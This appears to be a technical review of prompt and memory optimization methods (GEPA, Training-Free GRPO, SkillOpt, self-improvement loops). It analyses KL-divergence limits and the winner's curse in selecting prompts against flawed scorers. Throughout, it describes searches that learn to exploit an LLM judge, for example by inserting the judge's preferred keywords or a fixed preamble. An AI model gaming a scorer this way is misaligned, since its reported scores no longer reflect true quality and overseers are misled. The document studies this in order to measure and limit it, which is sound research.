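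### Rollout groups and written lessons

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a model attempts the same task several times. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

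*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the groups but replaces the weight changes with written lessons. The model attempts each task several times with the current list of lessons in its context. It then summarizes the attempts, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson. After each batch of tasks, it adds, deletes or edits entries in the list.

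For mathematics, Cai and colleagues made three passes over 100 problems, with five attempts per problem and one batch in each pass. This gave 1,500 scored attempts but only three updates of the list. For web searches, they made three passes over 100 queries with three attempts per query, for a total of 900 attempts.

Many of these attempts produce no lesson, because the method only learns from groups that contain both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, a group of five is mixed with probability

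1 − 0.8^5 − 0.2^5 ≈ 67%.

If attempts are independent and each has a 95% chance of success, a group of five has a 23% chance of containing both a success and a failure. For a group of three with an 80% success rate, the chance is 48%. The number of lessons per rollout therefore depends on the group size and on how hard the tasks are for the model.

Comparing attempts seems to help. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the agent's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 73.3% with groups of five attempts, but only to 69.3% with single attempts. The single-attempt version made a fifth as many attempts, so some or all of this difference may come from the extra attempts rather than from comparing them. When the model had to judge its own attempts without the correct answers, accuracy reached 68.9%.

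The method updates the list after each batch without testing whether the new list scores higher than the old one. It never selects a winner among complete lists, so nothing in it corresponds directly to the n in best-of-n. The scorer still influences the list because its marks determine which attempts the model treats as successes. If the contract judge passed explanations because they contained certain keywords, the model could write a lesson that recommends those keywords.

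### Four quantities in one budget

A budget figure combines at least four quantities: the number of candidates compared, the rounds of adaptation, the number of tasks behind each score, and the information the proposer gets from each score. The table lists them for best-of-n and three of the text searches.

| Search | Candidates in the final comparison | Rounds of adaptation | Tasks behind each final score | Information for the proposer |
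|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 answers per input | None | 1 | None |
| GEPA run by Lumer and colleagues | 7 versions | About 12 proposals | 24 | Scores, records of runs and written comments |
| Two-stage search by Zhou and Cheng | 20 of 100 prompts | Prompts on average 3.3 to 5.2 rewrites from the original, depending on model and benchmark | 300, or 122 on one benchmark | Scores, answers and feedback on training tasks |
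| Lessons by Cai and colleagues, mathematics | None | 3 updates | No final score | Comparisons of 5 attempts per problem |

With 2,400 rollouts, a developer could score 100 prompts on 24 tasks each, or 8 prompts on 300 tasks each. If a prompt passes half of all tasks, its measured pass rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 24 tasks and 3 points with 300. The first search compares more prompts using noisier scores, so luck has more influence on which prompt scores highest.

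The information returned with each score can matter as much as the number of scores. GEPA accepts a scorer that returns only a number, but the reflection model then receives little more than that number and a caption. Lumer and colleagues tested the difference with a fixed rollout budget. In their standard setup, the scorer named each aspect of citation quality and explained the weakest citations, and the optimized prompts raised the score on held-out tasks by 0.075 on average. With a single combined number instead, the held-out score fell by 0.021 on average. Each average covers only two runs, and in one of the single-number runs the search accepted no rewrite.

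Detailed feedback helped the proposer find changes that carried over to new tasks, but it can also reveal what a flawed scorer rewards. If a judge comments that an explanation omits the word "indemnity", the next rewrite can require the word in every explanation. A proposer given only scores would have to discover this by trial and error.

### Why 35 times fewer rollouts does not mean 35 times less pressure

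Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperformed GRPO with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That ratio matches their result on IFBench, a test of how well models follow precise instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But identifying that prompt as the best required further search, and GEPA's complete run took 3,593 rollouts. GRPO's complete run used 6.7 times as many.

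GRPO also performed poorly on this benchmark. The trained model scored 35.88% on the test set, compared with 36.90% for the original system and 38.61% for GEPA's prompt. The ratio therefore compares the rollouts used to get a small improvement with those used in a run that slightly lowered the test score.

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to evaluate candidates rather than to produce them. During the IFBench run, it called the reflection model only 17 times, and its 3,593 rollouts allowed at most 11 full passes over the 300 selection tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also count the feedback-set rollouts separately. On one benchmark, GEPA needed only six of these to match GRPO's best validation score, which is the number a single proposal uses.

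GRPO's 24,000 rollouts consisted of 500 training steps, each with 12 attempts at each of four tasks. Agrawal and colleagues accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update, so the weights may have changed as few as 25 times. The two methods may have been much closer in rounds of adaptation than in rollouts.

Each step of a text search can also change the model's behavior more than a GRPO step does. GRPO uses one number per attempt to adjust the weights slightly, whereas a single rewrite of the standing instructions can change the answer to every clause.

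None of this shows that GEPA puts more pressure on a scorer than GRPO does. The rollout ratio measures cost, which matters to anyone who pays for model calls. To compare pressure, comparing the two methods' true scores at equal proxy scores would be more informative, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### Agent memory as a search without an end

The searches described so far stop and return a fixed text. An agent that revises its memory after every episode keeps searching for as long as people use it, if scores influence the revisions. If each episode has g scored attempts and one revision, T episodes produce gT scores and T revisions, so limiting g does not cap the total number of scores. An agent that handles 50 tasks a day, with one scored attempt at each, passes 240 scores on its fifth day and reaches 18,250 after a year.

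*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) treats memory updates as steps in optimizing a model's context. In the paper's simplest case, each example adds at most one block of text, with at most B tokens, so N examples add at most NB tokens to the memory. If the model rereads the whole memory for each new example, the total memory text it processes can grow with the square of N.

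GraphMemory stores lessons as a network and retrieves only a few for each query. If it retrieves at most K blocks of up to B tokens each, the model reads at most K × B tokens of lessons, however many the system has stored. This cap does not limit the number of scored episodes that shape the memory. After each episode, a language model reviews the links between the lessons that were used and labels each link helpful, harmful or neutral. Retrieval then favours links with a better record, so later episodes can keep changing what the model reads without making the text longer. More episodes also strengthen any systematic error in the labels.

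A cap on memory size has a similar limitation, since the system can still replace old lessons with new ones when the memory is full. Farhat and colleagues compared GraphMemory with ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which keeps its lessons in a single growing playbook. In the experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, they capped the playbook at 80,000 tokens because it would otherwise have outgrown the model's context window.

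On one financial reasoning task, Farhat and colleagues ran each system through 500 training examples once. They tested its memory on 300 validation tasks after every 100 examples and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Each system could therefore revise its memory as many as 500 times, but they chose the final version from only five candidates. Testing those candidates took 1,500 validation runs, in addition to the 500 training examples.

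An agent in continuous use has no such end point unless a developer creates one, for example by freezing the memory after a fixed number of scored episodes. The count of episodes has to cover the memory's whole lifetime, so a new session does not reset it if the agent keeps the lessons from earlier sessions.

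## Does a small search keep the model's behaviour close to where it began?

For best-of-n, the number of draws limits how far a model's answers can move from the original ones. A search over prompts has a similar limit on the choice of prompt, but the chosen prompt can still change the model's answers by almost any amount.

### A limit on the choice of prompt

The prompt search closest to best-of-n draws N prompts independently from the same proposer, scores them and keeps the best. The percentile argument for answers carries over to a ranking of all the prompts that the proposer might write, with ties broken at random. The KL divergence between the winner's percentile and that of a single draw is exactly

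ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The rest follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If two distributions pass through the same random process, the KL divergence between them cannot increase. This applies twice:

1. A percentile corresponds to the same prompt whether that prompt won or the proposer simply drew it. The winning prompt's distribution therefore differs from the proposer's by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats.
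2. Given a prompt, the model answers new inputs in the same way however the search arrived at that prompt. The distribution of answers, averaged over all the prompts that might win, therefore obeys the same limit.

Both results follow directly from the best-of-n formula and hold for any scorer. With N = 16, the limit is 1.84 nats, and it applies to the explanations of 1,000 contract clauses taken together. Best-of-16 chooses separately for each clause, so it can move the whole set by 1,840 nats.

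Drawing candidates independently also limits how often a rare prompt can win. If the proposer writes a particular prompt once in 1,000 attempts on average, that prompt can win a search over 16 candidates at most 1.6% of the time.

### How far a single prompt can move the model

This limit compares the winner with a random prompt from the proposer, but a developer usually wants to compare it with the original prompt. With N = 1 the limit is zero because no selection takes place, but the developer has still replaced the original prompt with whatever the proposer wrote.

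The limit also averages over every prompt that might have won, but only one is used. Suppose 10% of the proposer's drafts tell the model to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble, and the judge always prefers those drafts. A search over 16 drafts picks one of them 81.5% of the time. This shifts the distribution of chosen prompts by only 1.42 nats, but the model's answers under the winning prompt can shift much further.

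Suppose the original model would produce that preamble with probability e^−50. This is less extreme than it sounds, since a preamble of 25 tokens has this probability if each token has a 13.5% chance of following the ones before it. An instruction that makes the preamble certain moves the model by at least

1 × ln(1/e^−50) = 50 nats.

The divergence under best-of-n never exceeds ln n, so reaching 50 nats would require at least e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21.

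A shift of 50 nats need not do any harm, since the preamble might be a polite sentence that readers skip.

Experiments with artificial prompts also show that short texts can have large effects. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a search for strings of at most ten tokens that make a model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for prompts that would produce a chosen distribution over the next token. They came closest when the target distribution was nearly certain or nearly random. Both studies looked at single tokens, and a proposer writing readable instructions may not find such strings. But the results give little reason to expect that a short prompt will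 change the model's behaviour only slightly.

### Feedback makes rare exploits common

The limit of ln N − (N − 1)/N also holds only if the candidates are independent. In a search such as GEPA, the proposer reads results before it writes the next prompt, so later candidates come from a different distribution from earlier ones.

Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts written without feedback contains a particular exploit, such as a list of the judge's preferred terms. Twenty independent prompts include it with probability

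1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that the proposer first reads the judge's critiques, which complain that those terms are missing. If each rewrite then has a 30% chance of including the exploit, three rounds find it with probability

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

Without feedback, the search would need about 1,070 prompts to have the same chance of finding the exploit. If the exploit always wins once the proposer has written it, the distribution of chosen prompts has moved by at least 3.9 nats, whereas choosing among three independent prompts can move it by at most 0.43 nats. The 30% figure is invented, and a real proposer may be much better or worse at spotting what a judge rewards, so the number of candidates alone isn't enough to tell whether a small search stays close to where it began.

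Even rejected candidates can influence a search. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) optimized skill documents, which contain instructions that an agent reads before each task. The system records which edits it rejected and how much each one lowered the score, then shows this record to the proposer. Without the record, test accuracy fell by 1.6 points on SearchQA (question answering), 4.6 points on SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) and 2.4 points on LiveMathematicianBench (mathematics). The final documents contained only one to four accepted edits, but that count doesn't include the information the proposer gained from rejected edits.

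### From distance to errors in the scorer

In the comparison of training, selection and prompting introduced earlier, Wahi asks when a limit on a search also limits how much the scorer can overrate the result. Wahi first distinguishes artifact constraints, which restrict the text (for example, its length, the number of edits or the number of examples), from behavioural constraints, which restrict how far the model's answers may move. No fixed rule converts one into the other. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but this alone does not usefully limit KL divergence.

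Wahi then defines the gap as the average proxy score minus the average true score, both on the same scale. The main assumption is an error envelope, a function that limits the size of the gap at each distance from the original model. If the gap never exceeds 0.1 within 1 nat, for example, then by definition no search that stays within 1 nat can produce a larger gap. The difficulty lies in estimating the envelope for a real judge and in showing, by some means other than counting edits, that the search stays within 1 nat.

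Another result needs no envelope. If the scorer's error on any answer always lies within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most

M × √(KL/2).

Wahi derives this from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. With M = 1, a shift of 0.02 nats can change the gap by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit equals M, which rules nothing out because the average error can never change by more than M. Best-of-16 is close to this point at 1.84 nats, and the fixed preamble is far beyond it at 50 nats.

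Wahi's inclusion result is that if one method can produce every behaviour another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large. Lowering a prompt's length limit from 2,000 tokens to 200 therefore cannot enlarge the worst gap, since every prompt that fits the lower limit also fits the higher one. It may not shrink the gap either, because the worst exploit might fit in a single sentence. The result does not establish that training is riskier than prompting, because a particular training method may be unable to reproduce every prompted behaviour, and a search through a larger set of behaviours may miss an exploit that a narrower search finds quickly.

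We also can't rank methods by distance alone. In Wahi's three-output example from the first section, the original model has a gap of 1/3. The larger shift never raises the gap above that, while the much smaller shift raises it to 0.4.

A larger example with five possible outputs shows that the location of an error matters. Wahi gives each output a true score and a score from each of two flawed proxies.

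| Output | Original probability | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while proxy B overrates a, the most common and least useful output. Wahi compares best-of-n with simple mathematical stand-ins for training and prompting. The stand-in for training can shift probability freely among the outputs, subject to a penalty on KL divergence. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along one fixed line, from a towards e or back, up to a set limit.

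The average true score starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, but as n grows further, best-of-n returns output e more often and the score falls towards 0.10. The stand-in for training peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at its strongest setting. The stand-in for prompting reaches 0.60 at its limit, because it cannot concentrate entirely on e.

Under proxy B, all three methods reduce the true score as they favour output a. At its limit, the stand-in for prompting has a proxy score of 0.87 and a true score of only 0.04. The harmful shift under proxy B is smaller than the helpful shift under proxy A (0.44 nats compared with 1.22, calculated from Wahi's numbers).

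This is an exact calculation on invented numbers, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models. The stand-in for prompting is also more restricted than a real prompt, since it can make e at most about 400 times more likely relative to a. This limit effectively constrains behaviour, which is why the method avoided the worst of proxy A. Capping the length of a real prompt does not provide this protection.

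### Edit caps and length limits

Some text searches nevertheless limit the size of each revision, much as a KL penalty limits how far training moves a model. SkillOpt caps the number of edits per step, a limit Yang and colleagues call a "textual learning rate". Its proposer suggests additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them by expected usefulness, and applies only the top few. By default, the cap starts at four edits and falls to two. The system keeps the revised document only if it scores strictly higher on the selection set.

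The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks when GPT-5.5 served as both proposer and agent.

| Maximum edits per step | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill document | 77.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| No cap | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |

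Even with a limit of one edit per step, accuracy on SpreadsheetBench rose by almost 36 points, nearly the same gain as with a limit of 16. The limit did not keep the agent's behaviour close to where it began. This change was an improvement, but an edit that exploited a flawed scorer could have had just as large an effect.

Yang and colleagues use the cap mainly to keep the search stable, since a large rewrite can erase useful rules or introduce contradictions. They conclude that any moderate cap beats rewriting without one, but the results in their table are mixed. A cap of eight did worse than no cap on SpreadsheetBench, and a cap of four did slightly worse on LiveMathematicianBench. In a separate comparison, the default setting scored 61.3 on LiveMathematicianBench, 4.8 points above the table's result for a cap of four. Differences between runs may therefore be as large as the benefit of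 the cap.

What counts as one edit also varies. In *DUET* (2026), a method that alternately improves an agent and the grader that scores it, each unbroken block of changed tokens in a prompt counts as one edit, whatever its length. Adding an instruction to begin every answer with a fixed preamble is therefore a single edit. As in SkillOpt, the limit falls from four edits to two, but a revision can exceed it. If a revision is more than 15% over the limit, the search retries once, and it rejects the new revision only if that has more than twice the permitted number of edits. The first update has no limit, so that the search can write a complete prompt from scratch.

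Wahi also points out that capping the changes in each round does not limit the total, so many small revisions can add up to a large one, and that even a short rule can contain a complete scoring shortcut. Wahi still recommends such caps because they make each revision easier to review and reduce how much material from the evaluation can enter the prompt at once.

The length of a text is no better a guide to behaviour. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) examines how 59 edits to skill documents changed the number of input tokens that the agent processed. The edits had their effect mostly by changing what the agent did. The change in the document's length explained only 10% of the variation in that effect, while the change in the number of turns the agent took explained 93%, partly because an agent typically rereads its earlier work at every turn.

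The search also did not filter out this side effect. The 30 edits it kept raised input tokens by about 10% on average, and the 29 it rejected raised them by about 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scorer did not measure cost, so the agent's behaviour drifted in that respect whether or not an edit passed the test.

Limits on the prompt itself can work better when the prompt consists of numbers. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender system that learns vectors to place in the model's input instead of words. Without a limit, the vectors kept moving away from their starting point, and the share of valid outputs began to fall once they had moved further than 0.5. A penalty on larger movements kept them near that distance, and all outputs remained valid. Distance is a reasonable guide here because a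 small change to a vector usually has a small effect on the output. The same isn't true of words, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

Even an accurate limit on KL divergence would not solve the whole problem, because the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested improved the gold score no more than early stopping did.

### Best-of-n with an optimized prompt

Developers can also combine the two methods, first optimizing the prompt and then drawing several answers to each input. The best-of-n limit still applies, but it limits only the distance from the model with the optimized prompt, not from the model with the original prompt.

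Suppose 0.1% of explanations contain the judge's keywords under the original prompt, and an optimized prompt raises this to 10%. Best-of-16 sampling with the optimized prompt then raises it to 81.5%. The table gives the KL divergence when explanations are classed only by whether they contain the keywords.

| Change | Share with keywords | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt to optimized prompt | 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 |
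| Optimized prompt to best-of-16 | 10% to 81.5% | 1.42 |
| Original prompt to best-of-16 with the optimized prompt | 0.1% to 81.5% | 5.15 |

The KL divergence of the whole change is nearly three times the sum of the divergences of its steps. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so that sum is not an upper limit on the total. Best-of-16 with the original prompt would return an explanation with keywords only 1.6% of the time, and reaching 81.5% would take about 1,700 draws.

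A stricter measure, the largest factor by which any answer becomes more likely, does combine. If the new prompt makes no answer more than R times as likely as before, and best-of-n makes none more than n times as likely, then together they make none more than R × n times as likely, so the total divergence is at most ln R + ln n. In this example, R is 100 and the limit is 7.4 nats. But R is at least e^50 for the fixed preamble, and nothing in an ordinary prompt search keeps R small.

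The number of draws also affects which prompt is best. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two questions. One prompt leads to the correct answer 40% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, while another reaches 62% on both. With a single answer per question, the first prompt is better on average, at 65% against 62%. If the system draws ten answers per question and returns the most common one, the first prompt drops to 63% and the second rises to 77%.

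Their experiments with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed similar reversals. On mathematics problems, the prompt that worked best with a small number of answers did worse than another as the number grew. When they used best-of-n to find helpful and harmless replies, the best combination of prompt and n depended on how much weight they gave to helpfulness and harmlessness. They therefore recommend choosing the prompt and n together.

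This advice makes sense if the scorer is accurate. If the scorer is flawed, following it may favour prompts that produce an exploit only occasionally. A prompt that puts keywords into 10% of explanations has little effect on the average proxy score, but under best-of-16 most of the returned explanations contain them. Testing the prompt on single answers would mostly miss the problem, so a developer also needs an independent evaluation of the prompt and best-of-n together.

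### Measuring the change directly

Neither the number of candidates nor the size of an edit shows how far a prompt has moved the model, so the alternative is to measure the change directly. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) estimates the KL divergence between two prompts by sampling answers with one prompt, calculating each answer's log-probability under both, and averaging the difference. Measuring how far a new prompt has moved the model requires sampling the answers with that prompt. *Prompt Baking* (2024) calculates the same quantity token by token, adding up the differences along each sampled answer.

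Both methods require the model's probabilities, which providers of hosted models do not always make available. It also matters whether a divergence is given per token or for a whole answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how far a worked example in the prompt moved a model with 7 billion parameters. The example raised the model's success rate at choosing the right call to a software tool from 42% to 100%, at a divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model. Fine-tuning on such examples moved the model by 1.26 nats.

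At first sight, 0.68 nats is about as far as best-of-4 can move a model. But raising the success rate from 42% to 100% requires a divergence of at least

ln(1/0.42) ≈ 0.87 nats

per answer, if both rates describe randomly sampled answers. The reported figure is therefore probably an average per token. Over an answer of 100 tokens it would add up to 68 nats, far beyond the reach of best-of-n. The prompt still moved the model less than fine-tuning did. Each example was specific to its question, however, so a standing instruction might behave differently.

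Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, studied how the effects of prompt changes combine. They used the log-probabilities that 552 models assigned to a fixed set of answers to place each model on a map where squared distance is approximately proportional to KL divergence. Then they added the phrase "Let's think step by step", repeated the whole prompt, or did both. The shift from doing both was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median error of about 6%.

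If prompt edits generally combine in this way, their directions matter as much as their number. Ten edits that each move the model by 0.01 nats would total 0.1 nats if their directions were unrelated, but 1 nat if they all pointed the same way, because the distances add up before squaring. A search that keeps adding phrases that raise the judge's score would be closer to the second case. Its divergence would then grow with the square of the number of edits, as divergence in reinforcement learning roughly did with the number of training steps. This is still only a hypothesis, since Oyama and colleagues tested only two prompt changes and their map is reliable only for small shifts.

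For larger shifts, KL divergence can become unstable or infinite. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without information about the user's identity, and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the large-shift cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the divergence, and most of them began words associated with the user's identity. But the measure levels off, so it can barely distinguish a shift of 10 nats from one of 50.

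Wahi recommends recording a prompt's total length, its cumulative changes and any content taken from the evaluation, and, where possible, measuring changes in behaviour on separate inputs. None of the measurements above covers a whole prompt search against a flawed scorer. That would require measuring the KL divergence and an independent quality score for each prompt the search accepts, and would produce the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues plotted for best-of-n.

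## Luck in the winning score

A prompt's score on a selection set depends partly on which tasks are in the set, so choosing the highest-scoring prompt favours lucky prompts as well as good ones. Two quantities measure this luck. A prompt's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out tasks. The overstatement of a gain is the improvement on the selection set minus the improvement on held-out tasks. Neither measures the scorer's systematic errors.

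### The highest of several noisy scores

The highest score tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) illustrates this with prompts that are all equally good, so the one with the highest score is the luckiest.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias, also called the optimizer's curse, from Jensen's inequality. Here, the inequality means that the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the highest average score.

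The bias is easy to calculate if the errors in K scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The largest error then averages κ standard deviations, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. κ is 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and 2.34 for K = 64.

Suppose 16 prompts each pass half of all tasks. On a selection set of 16 tasks, each score has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the winner scores about 72% on average, 22 points above its true pass rate through luck alone. On 256 tasks, the standard error is 3.1 points and the winner averages about 55.5%. The table gives the luck in the winning score, in percentage points, for other combinations.

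| Prompts compared | 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 22.1 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

1,024 rollouts are enough to score 64 prompts on 16 tasks, 16 prompts on 64 tasks, or 4 prompts on 256 tasks. Luck adds 29 points to the winning score in the first case, 11 in the second and 3 in the third.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. On average, that part is the fraction from the first section, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the true pass rates of the 16 prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the fraction is 14% with 16 tasks and 72% with 256. With 16 tasks, the winner appears 24 points better than the average prompt but is really about 3 points better. With 256 tasks, it appears 10 points better and is really 7.5 points better, so using more tasks gives both a more accurate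 score and a better prompt.

Multiplying the winner's lead by this share corrects its expected value but does not change which prompt wins if all the scores are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in a winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

### Comparing rewrites with the current prompt

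Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend this calculation to loops that keep a change if it scores better. In each round, a proposer writes K new versions of the current prompt, the incumbent. The loop scores each version on the same n tasks as the incumbent, and its measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's.

Tasks that both prompts get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the noise in the measured gain comes only from tasks where their results differ. If a rewrite changes the result on 16% of tasks but has little effect on the average score, its measured gain has a standard deviation of about 10 points on 16 tasks and 2.5 points on 256.

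The errors of the K rewrites are correlated. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the selected tasks, every rewrite looks better by the same amount. Hu and Tang therefore divide the error into a shared part and an individual part. In their experiments, each accounted for roughly half of the variance. The shared part does not affect which rewrite wins, and on a fresh selection set it averages zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true gains and e that of their individual errors. If both are normally distributed, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

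κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

With K = 4, s = 7 points and e = 7 points, the overstatement is about 5.1 points. Using 16 times as many tasks reduces e to 1.75 points and the overstatement to 0.4 points.

This formula describes the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepting only rewrites with positive measured gains adds more luck, even with a single rewrite per round. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 7 points and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 7 points. The measured gain is positive 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 10.7 points, so the loop records an average gain of 3.7 points.

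Accepting any positive measured gain, which Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance, therefore works badly when most rewrites are harmful. If μ is the average true gain of a rewrite and the errors are independent, the rule that maximizes the expected improvement in one round accepts the best rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s².

With μ = −7, s = 7 and e = 7 points, this threshold is 7 points. With 16 times as many tasks, it falls to 0.4 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is best only if the average rewrite neither helps nor harms. The calculation covers only the current round, not how accepting a change affects later ones.

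In the worst case that Hu and Tang describe, all rewrites are equally harmful and the loop draws a fresh selection set each round. Suppose every rewrite lowers true performance by 5 points, and the measured gains have independent errors with a standard deviation of 7 points. With four rewrites per round, the greedy loop accepts one in 66% of rounds. True performance falls by an average of 3.3 points per round, even though every accepted rewrite shows a measured gain. With one rewrite per round, the average loss is 1.2 points. With four rewrites but 16 times as many tasks, it is 0.04 points.

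Random error alone can thus lower quality in such a loop. In the first section's model of best-of-n, independent normal noise never made the selected answer worse than an average draw. It doesn't make the selected rewrite worse than an average rewrite either, but here the average rewrite is worse than the prompt it replaces, so the selected rewrite can be too.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

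Hu and Tang tested this account with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which rewrote their own instructions. They used three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (matching bank customers' messages to 77 intents) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model was given four of its mistakes and generated four rewrites. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds. Another 600 examples formed the held-out set. Hu and Tang scored every answer against a fixed key, so their experiments measure luck without the effects of a biased judge.

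In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the held-out set. On TREC, most first rewrites of the short starting instruction helped. In later rounds, only 4 to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers changed this little. When Hu and Tang simulated selection with 16 tasks, 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real. Their normal model predicted the real share for 16 tasks and for larger sets with an average error of 6.4 percentage points.

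They then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a larger study with eight runs per condition. The mistakes shown to the proposer came from a separate pool of tasks, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance in percentage points. Inflation is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 selection tasks | Inflation, 16 selection tasks | Held-out gain, 256 selection tasks | Inflation, 256 selection tasks |
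|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, as Hu and Tang had predicted, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Larger selection sets brought larger held-out gains on TREC, as predicted, but not on GSM8K.

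The other three hypotheses failed. Based on earlier runs, Hu and Tang expected greedy acceptance with 16 tasks to make the model worse on Banking77. In the new runs, four of the eight loops lost accuracy, and the average change was close to zero, although the selection score rose by 12.5 points. They also expected two other acceptance rules, both more cautious, to beat greedy acceptance, but neither did.

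Because a one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the held-out gain was 0.2. With 256 tasks, the reported and held-out gains were 6.0 and 4.6 points on TREC, and 3.6 and 2.0 points on Banking77. Each average covers eight runs. Hu and Tang decided to add the last four after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

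### Lock-in on a reused selection set

Most loops reuse one selection set, so an incumbent that won by luck keeps its lucky score. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% got 12 of 16 tasks right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens 13% of the time if its luck is independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had scored 10, closer to its true accuracy, the rewrite would have a 49% chance. The lucky score also helps block harmful rewrites. One with a true accuracy of 50% has a 1% chance of replacing an incumbent that scored 12, compared with 11% for one that scored 10.

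Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It is weaker when the rewrites share more of the incumbent's luck. A light edit, for example, may leave most of the lucky answers unchanged, so the incumbent's inflated score is easier to beat.

Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The table compares, in percentage points, the overstatement of accepted changes with the model's predictions. "Later changes" are those that replaced an incumbent already selected on the same tasks.

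| Selection tasks | First-round changes, observed | First-round changes, predicted | Later changes, observed | Later changes, predicted for a fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

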